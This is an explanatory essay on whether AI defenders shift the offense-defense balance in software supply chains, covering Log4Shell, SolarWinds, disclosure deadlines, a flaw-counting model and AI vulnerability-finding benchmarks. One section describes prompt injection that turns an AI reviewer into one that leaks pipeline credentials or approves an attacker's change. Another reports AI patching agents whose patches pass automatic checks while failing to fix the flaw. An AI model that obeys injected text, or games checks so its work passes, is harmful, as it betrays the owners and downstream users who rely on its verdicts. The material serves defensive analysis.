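# Whether AI defenders shift the offense-defense balance in software supply chains

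## How software supply chains are attacked and guarded

A software supply chain consists of the components, people, build systems and registries that software passes through before it reaches its users. Developers usually assemble most of a program from packages (also called libraries or components) that handle common tasks such as compressing files or logging events, and write the rest themselves. Most of these packages are open source, which means anyone may read the code, use it and propose changes. Volunteers maintain many of them, including some that governments rely on.

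Building software from shared packages saves a lot of work, but it concentrates risk. An attacker who corrupts one popular package, or finds an unnoticed flaw in it, can reach everyone who uses it. Companies and open-source projects have begun to guard against this with AI defenders, tools built on language models that find flaws, vet packages, review code changes or sort incoming reports. Attackers have language models too, and they can write text that an AI defender will read. Whether defenders gain an advantage over attackers depends a good deal on where in the supply chain a tool is used and what kind of attack it faces.

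### The path of a component

Suppose a small library that writes log entries has a volunteer maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes and release new versions. The maintainer keeps the code in a repository, a shared store that holds every past version. A stranger who wants to add a feature submits a proposed change, usually called a pull request, which the maintainer reads and either merges into the code or rejects.

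The code then goes to the build pipeline, an automated system that tests it, turns it into a finished package and publishes it. (Developers often call this CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery.) The pipeline needs credentials to publish, which are secret keys that prove to other services that it acts for the project, so someone who gains control of the pipeline can often release software under the project's name. The finished package goes to a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, where developers can download it.

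A programmer at an online shop picks a popular website-building framework. It depends on the logging library, so the package manager, the program that fetches components, downloads both. The shop now runs the volunteer's code, though its programmer may never have heard of the volunteer. Real applications often have many more layers of dependencies.

Attackers have struck all along this path. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for protecting software against tampering, and its *Supply chain threats* pairs the steps with known incidents. At the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, a contractor with access to the repository slipped in a change that redirected money to the contractor. Attackers broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language, and inserted two malicious changes. At Codecov, which makes testing tools, an attacker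 used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location where customers downloaded the product. Someone else uploaded a package with a name very similar to Browserify, a JavaScript tool, to catch developers who mistyped it.

The attack on event-stream, another JavaScript package, came through an indirect dependency. The attacker controlled an innocuous component that event-stream relied on, and published a malicious version of it without any matching change to the public source code. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* applies its whole list of threats to every dependency, and to each dependency's own dependencies, so a break-in at the volunteer's repository also puts the shop at risk.

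### Accidents and sabotage

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. A malicious package contains deliberately harmful code and can be either a new package or a tampered release of a trusted one.

Log4Shell, the standard example of a supply-chain vulnerability, was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library for Java. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, traces the flaw to July 2013 in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). A member of the open-source community proposed a feature that let Log4j look up information on other servers, and the volunteers who ran the project reviewed the code and accepted it. Programs routinely log text that outsiders supply, so an attacker could use that text to make a program fetch and run code of the attacker's choosing. Nobody reported the flaw to the project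 for eight years, while developers built Log4j into thousands of other packages.

When the flaw in Log4j became public in December 2021, US government analysts rated its severity 10.0, the maximum. Five days later, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. No list existed of the products that contained Log4j, so many organizations had to search their own systems for it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. As far as the Cyber Safety Review Board could tell from patchy reporting, attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The Board still expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer.

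SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a network-monitoring program that many US agencies used. According to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service breached the company's networks as early as January 2019. The intruders first tried out their method with test code. From February 2020 they hid a backdoor, a means of remote access, in a file that SolarWinds then shipped to customers in ordinary updates. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The intruders then exploited a smaller group of valuable targets, mainly for espionage. The attack became known after FireEye, a security company, detected an intrusion into its own systems in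 November 2020.

A tool that would have caught Log4Shell could easily have missed the SolarWinds attack, partly because the two problems were in different places. The Log4j flaw was in public source code. The SolarWinds intruders had compromised the build platform and installed software there that added the malicious behavior during each build, so even a flawless scan of the code in the repository would have found nothing. More generally, according to SLSA, changes can enter at any link in the chain after a scan, so people may run code that differs from what was scanned.

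Finding a vulnerability also differs from recognizing a malicious package. A tool looking for vulnerabilities has to work out whether some unforeseen input could make code written in good faith do harm, and the developer has no reason to hide anything. Recognizing a malicious package requires judging the code's purpose, often from actions that are harmless in themselves, since many legitimate packages read files, open network connections and run commands during installation. Attackers can also study the detector, see what it flags and try again.

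A defense against one kind of attack can expose users to another. Installing the newest version of a program quickly can protect users against a known vulnerability, but it can also install malicious code that attackers have added to the update, as happened to SolarWinds customers who installed a backdoor this way.

An attacker can plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, sometimes called a "bugdoor". The SLSA framework lists this among the threats it does not address. The attacker may be an insider, as with the 2024 backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils, which came from someone who had become a trusted maintainer.

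### From a private report to a patch

Publishing the details of a vulnerability alerts attackers as well as users, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer or vendor, who prepares a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Both sides keep the details under embargo until a fix is available or a deadline passes. The flaw also receives an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of known flaws, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j, could assign that number itself because the CVE program authorizes it to do so for its own products.

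Log4Shell strained this process. An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported the flaw privately on November 24, 2021. Apache judged an embargo impractical for such widely used software and worked on the fix in public. Proposed changes were visible from November 29, and a release candidate, a near-final version for testing, followed on December 6. On December 9, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the social network WeChat. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to hypothesize that the company, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw from the release candidate, but could not verify this. Apache moved up the official release and published it with the CVE record on December 10, 16 days after the report.

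Researchers set disclosure deadlines because they cannot tell who else knows about a flaw. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, argued that attackers find the same flaws often enough to justify some urgency. It settled on 90 days as ambitious but achievable, and that became the usual window. From 2021, Project Zero allowed a further 30 days for users to install a fix. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

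AI is pushing vulnerability finders to abandon the 90-day window between reporting a flaw and publishing it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), published on November 13, announced that Project Zero will shorten its window to 60 days starting February 2, 2027, and to 30 days starting January 3, 2028. Language models have made it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw, and the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. Three days later, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, shortened the window from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 1, 2027. Anthropic also reports that different finders increasingly discover the same flaw.

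Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about how long to withhold technical details once a patch exists. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what the patch repaired. Silvanovich argues that models now do this almost at once, so withholding details after a patch is no longer meaningful and can give users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero has dropped its extra 30-day delay, though it still waits until day 90 to publish details if a vendor patches earlier, such as on day 47. Anthropic shortened its delay from 45 days to 30, keeping some delay so that users have time to install the fix before full technical details appear. If Silvanovich is right about the speed of attackers, this delay mostly hinders the less capable ones.

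Deadlines also put pressure on maintainers, many of whom have other jobs. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains some measures to ease this pressure. A human researcher normally confirms each finding before the company reports it, the report includes a candidate patch when the tools can produce one, and the company tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

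A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, as Willis (2025) noted when announcing an earlier change to Project Zero's policy. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the "patch gap", and it can be long for a component deep in the chain. In the example, the volunteer releases a repaired logging library, the framework's developers adopt it and release their own new version, and then the shop's programmer updates the framework and puts the new website into service. Attackers can study the volunteer's patch as soon as it is released.

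### What AI defenders do

AI defenders do three main jobs in the supply chain, and the jobs call for different material and different powers.

| Job | What the tool reads | What it decides | Access it usually holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding vulnerabilities | A project's source code, often with the results of running it in isolation | Whether some input could make the code do harm | Read access to the code and a place to run it |
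| Vetting packages | The package as published, including installation scripts and description | Whether the package is malicious | Copies of packages, sometimes with power to block a download |
| Reviewing changes | A proposed change, its description and the surrounding code | Whether the change is safe to accept | An account on the repository, often inside the build pipeline and near its credentials |

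Maintainers of critical open-source projects can apply to OSS Scanner, a free service from Anthropic that periodically scans their code with the company's strongest models. The service sends its findings directly to the maintainers, without requiring anyone at Anthropic to check them first. Anthropic exempts unreviewed findings from its new deadlines.

Change review usually requires the most trust. Many projects require a second person to approve every change, and an automated account that can approve changes can undermine this rule. As SLSA explains, an attacker who controls both such an account and a personal one can propose a change with one and approve it with the other. SLSA suggests barring automated accounts from contributing or reviewing code, or requiring extra human reviews where they do. A security tool in the build pipeline is an attractive target even without a language model,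 as the compromise of the vulnerability scanner Trivy showed.

Coding assistants are a separate class of tool from AI defenders. They write software at a developer's request, and may run commands or add new packages to a project in the process. The same language model can power both, and some products combine them. But an assistant's task is to produce working code, and it can introduce a vulnerability or choose a malicious package even when its user thinks it has done that task well.

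### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. A comment in a package or a pull request description may be enough, and AI defenders have to read both.

The weakness comes from how language models work. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, attackers enter database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as one run of text, and predicts the next token, a word or piece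 of a word, from everything before it. Nothing in that process separates instructions from material to examine. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favor its instructions or by marking the outside text as data, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no complete cure will ever be found.

What an attacker gains depends on what the tool can do. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it. The supply-chain counterpart is a deceived defender, an AI defender that gives a wrong verdict because an attacker misled it, such as passing a malicious package as clean. Prompt injection can cause this, but so can well-disguised code, which can fool a model as it fools a human reviewer. The owner of a deceived defender is roughly as well protected as they would have been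 without the tool, unless they relied on it and dropped other checks.

A turned defender is an AI defender that uses the access its owner gave it to do what an attacker wants. It might hand over the pipeline's credentials or approve the attacker's change, and the owner then loses something that was safe before the tool was installed. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much harm through a model as with direct access to the software it operates. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A tool reading a stranger's pull request would then hold no credentials that the stranger lacks, so it could comment on the change but not merge it.

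## What a shift in the offense-defense balance means and how to measure it

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit the attack. The idea comes from the study of war. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) starts from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who divided the balance into two parts, the effectiveness of effort spent on attack relative to effort spent on defense and the advantage of moving first. Most later writers kept only the first part. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million's worth, the ratio is 3 to 1. A technology that raises it to 4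 to 1 shifts the balance toward defense.

The ratio applies to software if we replace "take territory" with something like "get a working exploit for this library". But a single figure can mislead. An attacker who succeeds with $3 million against a defender's $1 million may not succeed with $6 million against $2 million, and many attacks succeed only partly or only some of the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore treat an attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and propose two measures. "Ratio-for-success" is D divided by the smallest A that brings a chosen level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two investments. The second is often more useful for AI because it shows who gains if attackers and defenders get equally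 better tools.

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) measures the balance by comparing what each side gains, minus what it spends. Its test case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. Both sides seem to have valued the nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so neither is likely to have worried much about these costs, even though a cost ratio would favor the defense.

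Slayton concludes that the offense-defense balance is meaningful only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. A software supply chain therefore has several balances, because finding a flaw in a popular library, getting a malicious release past a registry, and stealing credentials from a build pipeline are different operations. AI could shift some of these balances toward defenders and others toward attackers.

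Researchers can study whether AI shifts the balance toward attackers or defenders without knowing which side has the advantage today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes this approach, noting that scholars tend to think offense has the advantage but have reached no consensus.

### Attempts, successes and harm

The direction of a shift in the offense-defense balance depends on what one measures, and a rise in the number of attacks does not by itself show a shift. Suppose attackers try 1,000 times in one year to get malicious packages into a registry, and 100 attempts succeed. The next year AI makes attempts cheaper, so attackers make 3,000, but better vetting lets only 150 through. Each attempt is half as likely to succeed, but the number of successes, and the harm with it, has risen by half. If an attempt now costs a tenth as much, each success costs the attacker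 a fifth as much. Measured by the ratio of the attacker's costs to the registry's, attacking has become easier unless the registry's costs have fallen just as far.

Harm can also rise without a shift in the balance. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue that defenders work through while attackers exploit some of them. If AI quadruples the rates at which vulnerabilities appear, attackers exploit them and defenders fix them, the number open at a typical moment stays the same, but there would be four times as many successful attacks each month.

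In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) expect much of the increase to fall on "trailing-edge organizations", firms with old software and few security staff. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Such firms have often escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. Once attacks on them become cheap enough to be worth launching, these firms will suffer more even if they are no easier to break into.

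Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a shift toward defense makes harms less likely and less severe. This holds if attackers try no more often than before. The report also cautions that a recorded rise in attacks could come from better detection.

Measuring the balance directly is harder than counting incidents. Many breaches stay secret, and successful intruders rarely reveal their earlier failed attempts, which are part of the cost of an attack. Exercises do not provide this data either. An organizer of a cyber defense exercise at the US National Security Agency told Slayton that the staff did not record the number of attempts and that the event was too artificial to be a good source of data. Most published evidence therefore covers parts of the balance, such as how many flaws a tool finds or how soon maintainers fix them, and a model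 is needed to show how the parts combine.

### A program with N flaws

Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds each one with probability d. Maintainers fix a share f of the flaws the defender finds, and users install those fixes.

The defender's side closes any given flaw with probability df, so the flaw stays open with probability 1 − df. If the two searches are independent, the attacker both finds that flaw and can still use it with probability a(1 − df). The chance of getting nothing usable out of all N flaws is (1 − a(1 − df))^N. The chance that the attacker holds at least one usable flaw is therefore

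1 − (1 − a(1 − df))^N

The table applies this to a program with 20 flaws when both sides search equally well. The figures in parentheses are the average number of usable flaws the attacker holds, Na(1 − df).

| Share of the defender's finds fixed and installed | Both sides find 10% of flaws | Both sides find 50% | Both sides find 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 85% (1.8) | 99.7% (5.0) | 18% (0.2) |
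| 90% | 85% (1.8) | 99.8% (5.5) | 90% (2.2) |
| 10% | 88% (2.0) | almost 100% (9.5) | almost 100% (17.8) |

When fixes reach everyone, improving both sides' tools helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While the tools are weak, the two sides seldom find the same flaw, so most of what the attacker finds is still open. As both improve, the number of flaws the attacker finds grows faster than the number both find, until each side finds half of all flaws. After that, the number both find grows faster, so the attacker has fewer open flaws to exploit.

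Garfinkel and Dafoe derived this pattern from a simpler model in which the defender fixes everything it finds, and named it "offensive-then-defensive scaling". They found the same pattern in a model of land invasion, where a small army leaves gaps along a front and a large one can fill them. Applying the idea to automated vulnerability discovery, they thought it could favor either offense or defense in the short run. In the long run, they thought defense would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws and do so faster than new ones appeared.

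That long run may be far off. Even if defenders fix every flaw they find, an attacker is as likely to have a usable flaw when both sides find 90% of flaws as when both find 10%. If both sides start at 10%, users end up safer than they were at the start only once both find more than 90%.

Slow repair can cancel the gain entirely. If 90% of the defender's finds end in an installed fix, two nearly perfect searchers leave users slightly worse off than two poor ones. If only 10% do, two nearly perfect searchers leave the attacker with nearly 18 usable flaws out of 20. In general, when both sides find the same share a of N flaws and a fraction f of the defender's finds end in an installed fix, the attacker has Na(1 − fa) usable flaws on average. This number peaks at a = 1/(2f). If f is one half or less, the peak lies at or beyond a = 1, so every equal improvement in the tools favors the attacker.

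Attackers' and defenders' tools may not improve equally. If each side finds 10% of flaws and the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker has an 85% chance of holding a usable flaw. That chance falls to 64% if only the defender's share rises to 50%, and rises to almost 100% if only the attacker's share does. Unequal access to the strongest models could therefore matter more, for a time, than how strong the models are.

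### What the model leaves out

The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is doubtful when both run similar models over the same public code. They will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favors the defender. If both sides find the same half of the 20 flaws and every fix reaches users, the attacker has none left, compared with an average of five if the two sides search independently. The best analysis Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of in 2019, which they called inconclusive, suggested that attackers seldom rediscovered flaws that defenders had found. Project Zero and Anthropic now report growing overlap, which should help defenders, but the benefit is small if few flaws are fixed. At a fix rate of 10%, the attacker has 9 usable flaws left when both sides find the same half, compared with an average of 9.5 when they search independently.

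The formula also treats a defender's discovery as harmless when nobody installs the fix, although the patch can reveal the flaw to attackers. In the worst case, attackers learn of every flaw the defender finds, and the chance that a given flaw is usable becomes a(1 − d) + d(1 − f). Without the search, that chance would be a, so searching helps only if f is greater than 1 − a. If attackers would have found 10% of the flaws by themselves, more than 90% of the fixes have to reach users for the search to help, but if attackers would have found 90%, a fix rate above 10% is enough. Real disclosure reveals less than the worst case assumes, since finders keep details private and not every attacker studies patches. Still, the rule means that better attackers strengthen the case for searching, because patches reveal fewer flaws that those attackers would have missed.

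A program's stock of flaws is also not fixed. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an organization that adds new flaws with every release and can repair only a limited number in a given time. The backlog stays under control only if, over the long run, findings that need action arrive more slowly than staff can repair them. A tool that multiplies findings can therefore lower the fix rate, which the N-flaw model holds constant. Overloaded staff also sort reports less well, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones.

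Faghani also compares the time needed to repair a flaw with the time needed to exploit it. If repair takes 30 days and developing a reliable exploit takes 20, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI makes exploit development four times as fast and repair time stays the same, they are exposed for 25 days.

In Faghani's simulations of 260 connected systems, more repair capacity helped most when the network had a few heavily connected hubs and AI made discovery eight times as fast. Doubling repair capacity gave a final risk score of 0.66. Segmentation, which weakens the links along which a break-in spreads, gave 0.83, and the two together gave 0.62. However, the paper's abstract credits segmentation with the larger effect in networks of this kind. The simulations use assumed settings rather than data from any real organization, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't forecast actual risk.

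In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), each attacker working on an unpatched vulnerability also makes others more likely to join. The expected number of exploits then stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

Murphy and Stone point out that flaws differ in importance, that some attacks need several at once, and that a fix can introduce a new flaw. Stuxnet used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. An attacker who holds one flaw in a target that takes four to break still needs three more, so the formula overstates the danger.

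The largest omission for supply chains is deliberate sabotage. An attacker who publishes a malicious package does not have to search for a flaw, and the defender's chance of spotting the package depends on how the attacker adapts to the detector. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models this with an attacker's AI that makes a breach more likely whatever the defender does, and separately makes the defender's AI less effective. Each additional unit of attacker AI weakens the defense less than the one before.

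### When an AI defender is worth deploying

So far the worst an AI defender can do is fail or give away a flaw. A turned defender can do worse, so deployment has to pass a second test. Let H be the harm that the tool prevents in a year, p the probability that an attacker turns it during that year, and L the resulting loss. The tool lowers expected loss only if

H > pL

Suppose a review tool prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year but holds credentials that could cost its owner $5 million if an attacker used them. The tool is worth deploying only if the chance that an attacker turns it against its owner is below 2%. If the owner removes the credentials and limits the tool to reading code and posting comments, the worst loss in this example falls to $50,000. If the tool still prevents the same harm, it is worth deploying even if an attacker is certain to turn it against its owner. Cutting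 access is often the surer way to meet the condition for deployment, because the probability of compromise, p, is hard to estimate, while the loss, L, depends on permissions that the owner controls.

If each prompt injection attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining control of a defender's AI tool, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate in a test is therefore weak evidence about the overall risk of compromise unless we also know how often attackers can try and whether anyone would notice.

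The benefit H should include only harm that would have happened without the tool. A tool that catches what a human reviewer would have caught prevents very little additional harm. H can even be negative if the owner has dropped human review and an attacker deceives the tool.

People other than the tool's owner bear much of L. If an attacker uses a small library's review tool against the project, the volunteer who maintains it may lose a weekend, while thousands of companies install the malicious release that follows. Murphy and Stone note that firms are rarely liable for what a breach costs consumers or society. A tool that passes the test for its owner can therefore still fail it for everyone downstream.

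The deployment condition can be met even when the balance is shifting toward attackers. Attackers will use AI whether or not a maintainer does, so the maintainer may still be better off with an AI defender than without one.

### The argument that AI defenders favor defense

1. AI defenders can find a large majority of the exploitable flaws in the code they search. A count of findings cannot establish this, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to begin with. Better evidence would be the share of planted or already known flaws that a tool finds, and the number of serious flaws that others later discover in code it has searched.

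2. Defenders can search first. Slayton observes that defenders have complete access to their own systems and attackers have only limited ways in. Open source weakens this advantage, since attackers can read the same code, but maintainers can still check a change before releasing it. The evidence to look for is how many flaws tools catch before release, and which side gets the strongest models sooner.

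3. Maintainers fix what the tools find, and users install the fixes, before attackers can exploit the flaws. Fix rates bear on this, as do the times from report to installation, compared with the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into an exploit.

4. AI is more useful for detecting deception than for practicing it. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, holds that defense has more to gain from automation because offense requires creative deception. A fair test would let attackers who know the detector disguise malicious packages and changes, and would count false alarms as well as misses.

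5. AI defenders prevent more harm than they cause when attackers turn them. The evidence would include recorded compromises, the success of persistent prompt injection against deployed tools, and the access those tools hold.

If all five premises hold, an attacker needs more resources than before to achieve the same result. The argument could hold for vulnerabilities but not for malicious packages, or the reverse.

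### The argument that AI defenders favor offense

1. An attacker needs one way in, and defenders have to close all of them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists this first among the usual reasons for expecting AI to help attackers. Its force depends on how many separate flaws real attacks require, and on how often a second layer of defense stops an intruder who has passed the first.

2. AI speeds up discovery and exploitation more than repair. If this is right, backlogs of confirmed flaws should grow after projects adopt AI tools, and exploits should follow patches more and more closely.

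3. Attackers can afford to fail far more often than maintainers can. A model can write a plausible but false security report in seconds, and experts may spend hours or days checking it, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). The same paper cites research on malicious patches in which attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending and automated defenses detected around 62% of attacks. The premise would weaken if AI triage made checking nearly as cheap as submitting.

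4. Defenders have to keep software running, so they adopt fixes and new tools slowly. One way to test this is to record how often AI-written fixes break something. *Cybersecurity AI* offers some evidence against the premise, from contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems and lost points for downtime. Once defenders had to keep their services available, the success rates of attack and defense did not differ significantly. That does not establish that the sides were equal, and a contest has no customers who put off updates for months.

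5. AI defenders give attackers a new way in. How much this matters depends on how often attackers turn the tools, and on whether they find credentials there that they could not have stolen more easily elsewhere.

If these premises hold, an attacker gets further for the same money, even against a project that uses AI.

AI defenders may find nearly all flaws, and attackers may still need only one, so the two arguments start from compatible premises. If there are 20 flaws, both sides find nearly all of them, and defenders fix 90%, attackers still know of about two unfixed flaws. Much of the disagreement about vulnerabilities is therefore about repair.

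Bengio and colleagues consider the offense-defense balance uncertain and think that how it changes depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. For example, without standard methods for assuring the quality of AI tools, defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt tools whose reliability they cannot establish, a difficulty attackers do not face.

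## AI tools that find vulnerabilities

AI tools now find vulnerabilities in large, heavily tested programs faster than human teams. Whether this favors defense depends on the share of a program's flaws that defenders find. In the N-flaw model, if both sides start at 10% and improve equally, that share has to pass 90% before the improvement favors defense. Researchers can measure the share directly for flaws they have planted, and less reliably for known flaws. They have only indirect evidence for flaws that nobody has found.

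### How a scanning agent works

Before language models, developers relied mostly on two kinds of automated search. A pattern-matching scanner compares source code with a list of risky constructions, such as copying text into memory without checking its length. It is fast and uses little computing power, but it flags a lot of harmless code and can miss flaws caused by interactions between distant parts of a program. A fuzzer runs the program on many altered inputs and detects crashes. A crash is strong evidence of a flaw, but random alterations rarely produce an input that passes strict format checks, so the code behind those checks may go untested.

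A scanning agent is a language model that can search a project's files, run programs and act on the results. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system codenamed MDASH, which combines more than 100 specialized agents running on several models. Suppose it examines an image library that works out how much memory a picture needs from the width and height stated in the file, and that goes wrong when those numbers are very large. MDASH would proceed in five stages:

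1. It indexes the code, studies past changes and maps the places where data from outsiders enters, such as the functions that open image files.
2. Agents read the code along likely paths and write hypotheses with evidence. One of them notes that a file could declare a size too large for the calculation.
3. Other agents produce arguments for and against each hypothesis. If an earlier function already rejects oversized pictures, the hypothesis fails here.
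4. The system merges hypotheses that describe the same flaw.
5. An agent builds an input meant to trigger the flaw and runs the program with a sanitizer, a set of added checks that report illegal uses of memory. If the program fails as predicted, a maintainer can use the same input to reproduce the failure.

One flaw that MDASH found in a Windows networking service spanned six source files. Two parts of the program each released the same piece of memory, which could have let an attacker with no account run code on the machine. The best clue was that the program handled the same operation correctly elsewhere, and a tool that examines one file at a time cannot make that comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a similar approach for the company's scanner, which traces data across files instead of searching for known patterns.

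The final test helps the agent as well as the maintainer, because the agent can use it to check each attempt and keep trying until one works. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls such a test a "task verifier". Memory errors suit this method because a sanitizer clearly shows whether one occurred. A missing permission check may not cause a crash, in which case the agent needs another way to tell whether it is right.

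### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test with planted flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest, describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenges based on real open-source projects. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credits. The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones, so that the models could not rely on memorized answers.

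According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists found 54 (86%) of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68%) across 54 million lines of code. DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws, so Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* still gives the lower figures of 77% and 61%.

Both versions pool the results of all seven finalists, counting a flaw as found if any one system found it, so the percentages overstate what a maintainer could expect from a single tool. One finalist, Lacrosse, generated over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw and then crashed. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through.

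Language models were also only partly responsible for the 86%. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws in favorable conditions, pointing it at the right parts of each project and giving it up to six hours. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer missed, often because triggering them required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or text in a particular encoding. Neither the fuzzer nor the finalists found the remaining seven.

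The contest was a weaker test of repair. When Zhang and colleagues gave two basic AI patching agents a proof of each flaw, 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found them wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 soon after the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The systems found these flaws in August 2025, using models that later ones have far surpassed.

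### Tests on known flaws

The *CyberGym* benchmark (2025) best shows the improvement. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In its standard test, an agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Without extended reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate, at 17.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 7.7% to 22.0% when it could reason at length before answering.

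Models now find over 85% of the flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A mid-2026 LLM Stats leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. Microsoft's MDASH scored 88.45% in May and 96.5% in June, but the June score counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the one described, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026).

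MDASH failed on 52 tasks in June. In 34, it reached the last stage but could not build a working input, and in 10 it found the right flaw but dismissed it as a false alarm. It missed the flaw entirely in only 8. A maintainer can often repair a flaw without a working proof, so the score may understate what the tool can do for defenders. When Microsoft switched to newer OpenAI models, including a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, the system solved 23 of the 52.

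Small differences between the top CyberGym scores mean little. The security company depthfirst found in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that some failures came from mismatches between a task's description, its patch and its scoring, so a rise from 90% to 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark.

A larger problem is that CyberGym gives agents a description of the flaw, which nobody searching for an unknown flaw has. In May, 82% of the failures in which MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code came from tasks whose descriptions named no function or file. CyberGym therefore measures how well an agent can confirm a flaw after being pointed toward it. It does not directly estimate the share of flaws an agent would find unaided, which is d in the N-flaw model.

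Microsoft tested MDASH, an AI tool that finds vulnerabilities, on a sample device driver that it uses in job interviews and had never published. Microsoft reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in the driver and raised no false alarms. In a second test, on old versions of two Windows components, MDASH found 96% of the 28 flaws that people had confirmed in one component over five years, and all 7 in the other.

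These results would satisfy the 90% condition if they carried over to unknown flaws, but there are reasons to think they won't entirely. The samples are small, and for the first component Microsoft had written an add-on that built test files in the right format. The historical flaws are also a biased sample, because they include only flaws that somebody found. A flaw that experts missed for five years isn't among the 28, so an AI tool could miss every such flaw and still score 100%.

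### Firefox and other software in use

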